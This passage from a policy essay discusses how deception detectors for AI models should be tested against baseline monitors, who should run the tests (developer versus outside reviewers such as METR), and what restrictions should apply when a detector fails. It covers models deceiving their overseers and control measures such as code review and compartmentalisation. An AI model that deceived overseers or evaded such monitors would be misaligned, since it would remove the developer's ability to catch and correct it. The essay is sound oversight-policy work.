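Anthropic has already set and met a roughly similar goal for finding jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method that "matches or exceeds" the combined abilities of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October. So a developer can commit to a comparison with a baseline and carry it out, although in this case Anthropic also judged the result.

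That goal had one named competitor, and both sides were looking for the same kind of thing. Requiring a detector to beat a list of methods causes more trouble. If a detector and five baselines are all equally good, the detector has a one-in-six chance of ranking first. It could pass in March and fail in June because of noise in the test, or because somebody released a better text monitor, even though it worked as well as before. Rankings also change from one model to the next, as the comparisons of probes and prompts on different Gemma models showed.

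A more serious flaw is that requiring a detector to rank first would reject one that comes second overall but finds most of the lies that the text monitor missed, so a developer would discard protection it already had.

This version of the requirement makes sense when a developer can run only one method. For example, a developer that can run only one check on each of a billion messages a day should choose the one that catches the most within its budget. Few commitments involve such a choice, because a company willing to withdraw a valuable model after an alarm can afford to run two monitors first.

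### Who would run the test

The developer has the most to lose from a sensitive detector, so it shouldn't write or score the test. But an outsider can't run the test alone, because only the developer has the activations of an unreleased model. The developer could instead submit the detector and its other monitors in final form. An outside reviewer would then supply secret tasks, watch the developer run all the methods on them, and calculate the results.

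Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports would mostly suit the job of testing detectors. Reviewers must have incentives to be candid and understand how evaluations can mislead. They and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. The company asks for public comments within 30 days. However, a detector would need testing well before the rules require a full outside review. They require one only when a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

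Anthropic could veto publication of the October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that they didn't change their conclusions. For the November review, METR received much more private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact. A test of a detector needs at least the November terms, and the developer shouldn't be able to veto a failing result.

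Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small to act as a check, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The criticism applies less to a detector test than to a general risk review, because the reviewer would count catches and false alarms by rules fixed beforehand. But it still applies to the choice of tasks, where a friendly reviewer could make the test too easy. To reduce that risk, two reviewers could each write half of the tasks. Revocable access is harder to fix without a contract or a law.

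A single reviewer could also test several companies' detectors on the same kinds of deception. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a joint test, companies would share the cost of building deceptive tasks, and it would be harder for any one of them to negotiate an easier version. Each developer would have to repeat the test for every new model, since a probe's weights fit the activations of the model it was trained on.

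### When a detector fails

A failed test means something different for a detector than for a capability. If novices with a model do no better than the control group, that is evidence that the model isn't dangerous in that way, and the commitment rightly doesn't take effect. If investigators with a detector do no better than those without it, the result doesn't show whether the model deceives anyone, so it is a reason to replace the detector while keeping the commitment.

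A commitment should therefore state separately what it is meant to prevent and which instruments count as evidence. Otherwise a developer could escape its promise by building a poor detector, and would have little reason to pay for a good one. A clause for failure might read:

> A detector that fails its test may no longer trigger this commitment. The best-performing monitor that passed will replace it. If no monitor passed, the model may not approve changes to the developer's security or training systems, and people must review all code it writes for those systems.

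The second sentence also protects against a developer that deliberately improves a baseline to disqualify a detector it dislikes. If the improved text monitor beats the detector, it replaces the detector as the trigger, so the commitment ends up with a better trigger.

The last sentence covers the case where nobody has a working detector, which may be the present situation for strategic deception. The restrictions then depend on what the model could do with its access. They resemble the measures Anthropic expects to need at its misalignment threshold, which include compartmentalisation, code review and monitoring, alongside evidence about the model's inclinations. A working detector might let a developer relax some of these restrictions, which gives developers a reason to invest in building one.

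The fallback can't be so harsh that the developer would abandon the whole commitment rather than accept it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic's 2026 policy for dropping unilateral promises to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk, and Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Limits on a model's access are easier to maintain than an indefinite halt, particularly if no detector passes for several years.

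A developer could still misuse the failure clause after an alarm by ordering a new test and hoping that the detector fails. Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax their rules, but wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event. Likewise, if the detector has already raised an alarm, the developer should have to finish the investigation even if the detector fails a later test.
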